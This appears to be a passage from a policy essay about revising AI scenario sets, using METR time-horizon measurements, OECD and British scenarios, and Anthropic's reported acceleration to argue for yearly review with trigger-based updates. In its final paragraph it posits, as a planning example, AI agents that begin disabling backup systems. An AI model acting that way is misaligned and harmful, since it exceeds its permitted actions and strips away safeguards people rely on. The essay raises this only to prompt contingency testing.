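With a four-month doubling time, AI would reach the OECD's figure for mid-2030 two and a half years early. Even at the OECD's own growth rate, AI would reach it about a year early, because it started from a higher level. The Progress Slows scenario looks even more out of date. Its figure for mid-2030 is two days (48 hours), which AI would have reached in October 2026 with a four-month doubling time.

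These dates are extrapolations. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable using its January tasks, and 576 hours is 36 times that limit. METR had timed human experts on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

The revision also changed the results for models that hadn't changed. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. A government with a trigger at 200 minutes would have seen GPT-5 cross it because METR had changed the test. Whenever the measure changes, planners should recalculate the earlier values and the trigger before they act.

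### What a rising indicator can miss

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check, but much real work has neither. METR finds that AI does worse on messier tasks. It also compares how long its tasks take people to how long they would take a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

METR returned to the problem in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on how public models perform in work related to AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but judgement lags behind. When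 AI models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks AI can do. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, and says that OpenAI's own measure, at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predict. The data describe the work the companies' staff give to AI, so they may not show what AI could do. But for a ministry that wants to know how soon AI will change ordinary offices, real work is probably the better guide.

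Other evidence points towards acceleration. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

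Anthropic's pace looks more like the OECD's Progress Accelerates scenario than Progress Continues. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling comes 10% faster than the last, so the pace takes about three years to double. Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace in about one year. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary and show that their scenario would arrive in 2027 if it were 30% and in 2034 if it were 3%.

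The evidence has a serious weakness, however, because Anthropic removed most of the material that METR considered most useful, citing confidentiality. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow, and Anthropic's benchmarks measure work that is easy to check.

A planner shouldn't combine all this into one score, because rapid progress on checkable tasks can occur alongside slow progress in judgement, and the two call for different preparations. Software that finds security flaws may arrive years before software that can run a ministry. A scenario set that treats capability as a single number can't represent that gap, but the OECD's variants can because they let different abilities advance at different speeds.

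### When to revise the set

Delays in publication make a scenario set old before anyone uses it. The first British set was ready for the November 2023 summit but wasn't published until April 2025, 17 months later. In that time, the length of tasks AI could complete grew more than fivefold if it doubled every seven months, or 19-fold if it doubled every four. The replacement set came out in June 2026, so the public version was current for 14 months.

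The OECD paper came out only about four months after its last evidence, but in that time AI passed the paper's four-hour figure for its Progress Stalls scenario. METR's December 2025 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was almost five hours.

AI progress could still stall next year, but at a much higher level than the paper assumed. Planners should keep the stall scenario and raise the level at which progress stops. They should also check their growth assumptions, which the IEA failed to do for solar power.

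A fixed schedule alone won't be enough. The OECD's figures for Progress Slows and Progress Continues differ by a factor of 12, and at a four-month doubling AI would cover that distance in about 14 months. A set revised every three years could pass from one scenario to the next, and well beyond it, between editions. Planners should therefore review the set at least once a year, and sooner if one of these things happens:

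- An indicator reaches a scenario's 2030 level before 2028.
- A serious event fits none of the scenarios, as the seizure of Crimea fitted none of Norway's classes.
- The organisation behind an indicator changes how it measures.
- New evidence moves an estimate across a threshold that would change a major decision.

If the government revises the set too often, departments may not have enough time to test their plans, and they can't compare results from different editions. The government could keep the main stories stable for two years and publish a short update every six months with new figures, indicators and incidents. It should remove a severe scenario only if it explains in the update which of the scenario's causes no longer seems possible or which decision the scenario no longer affects.

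Each update should also list the assumptions that changed, so that departments know which tests to repeat. For example, if the only change is the level at which AI progress is assumed to stall, the health department does not need to repeat its Take-Off tests. If AI agents have begun to disable backup systems, it should test its medicine plan again that week.
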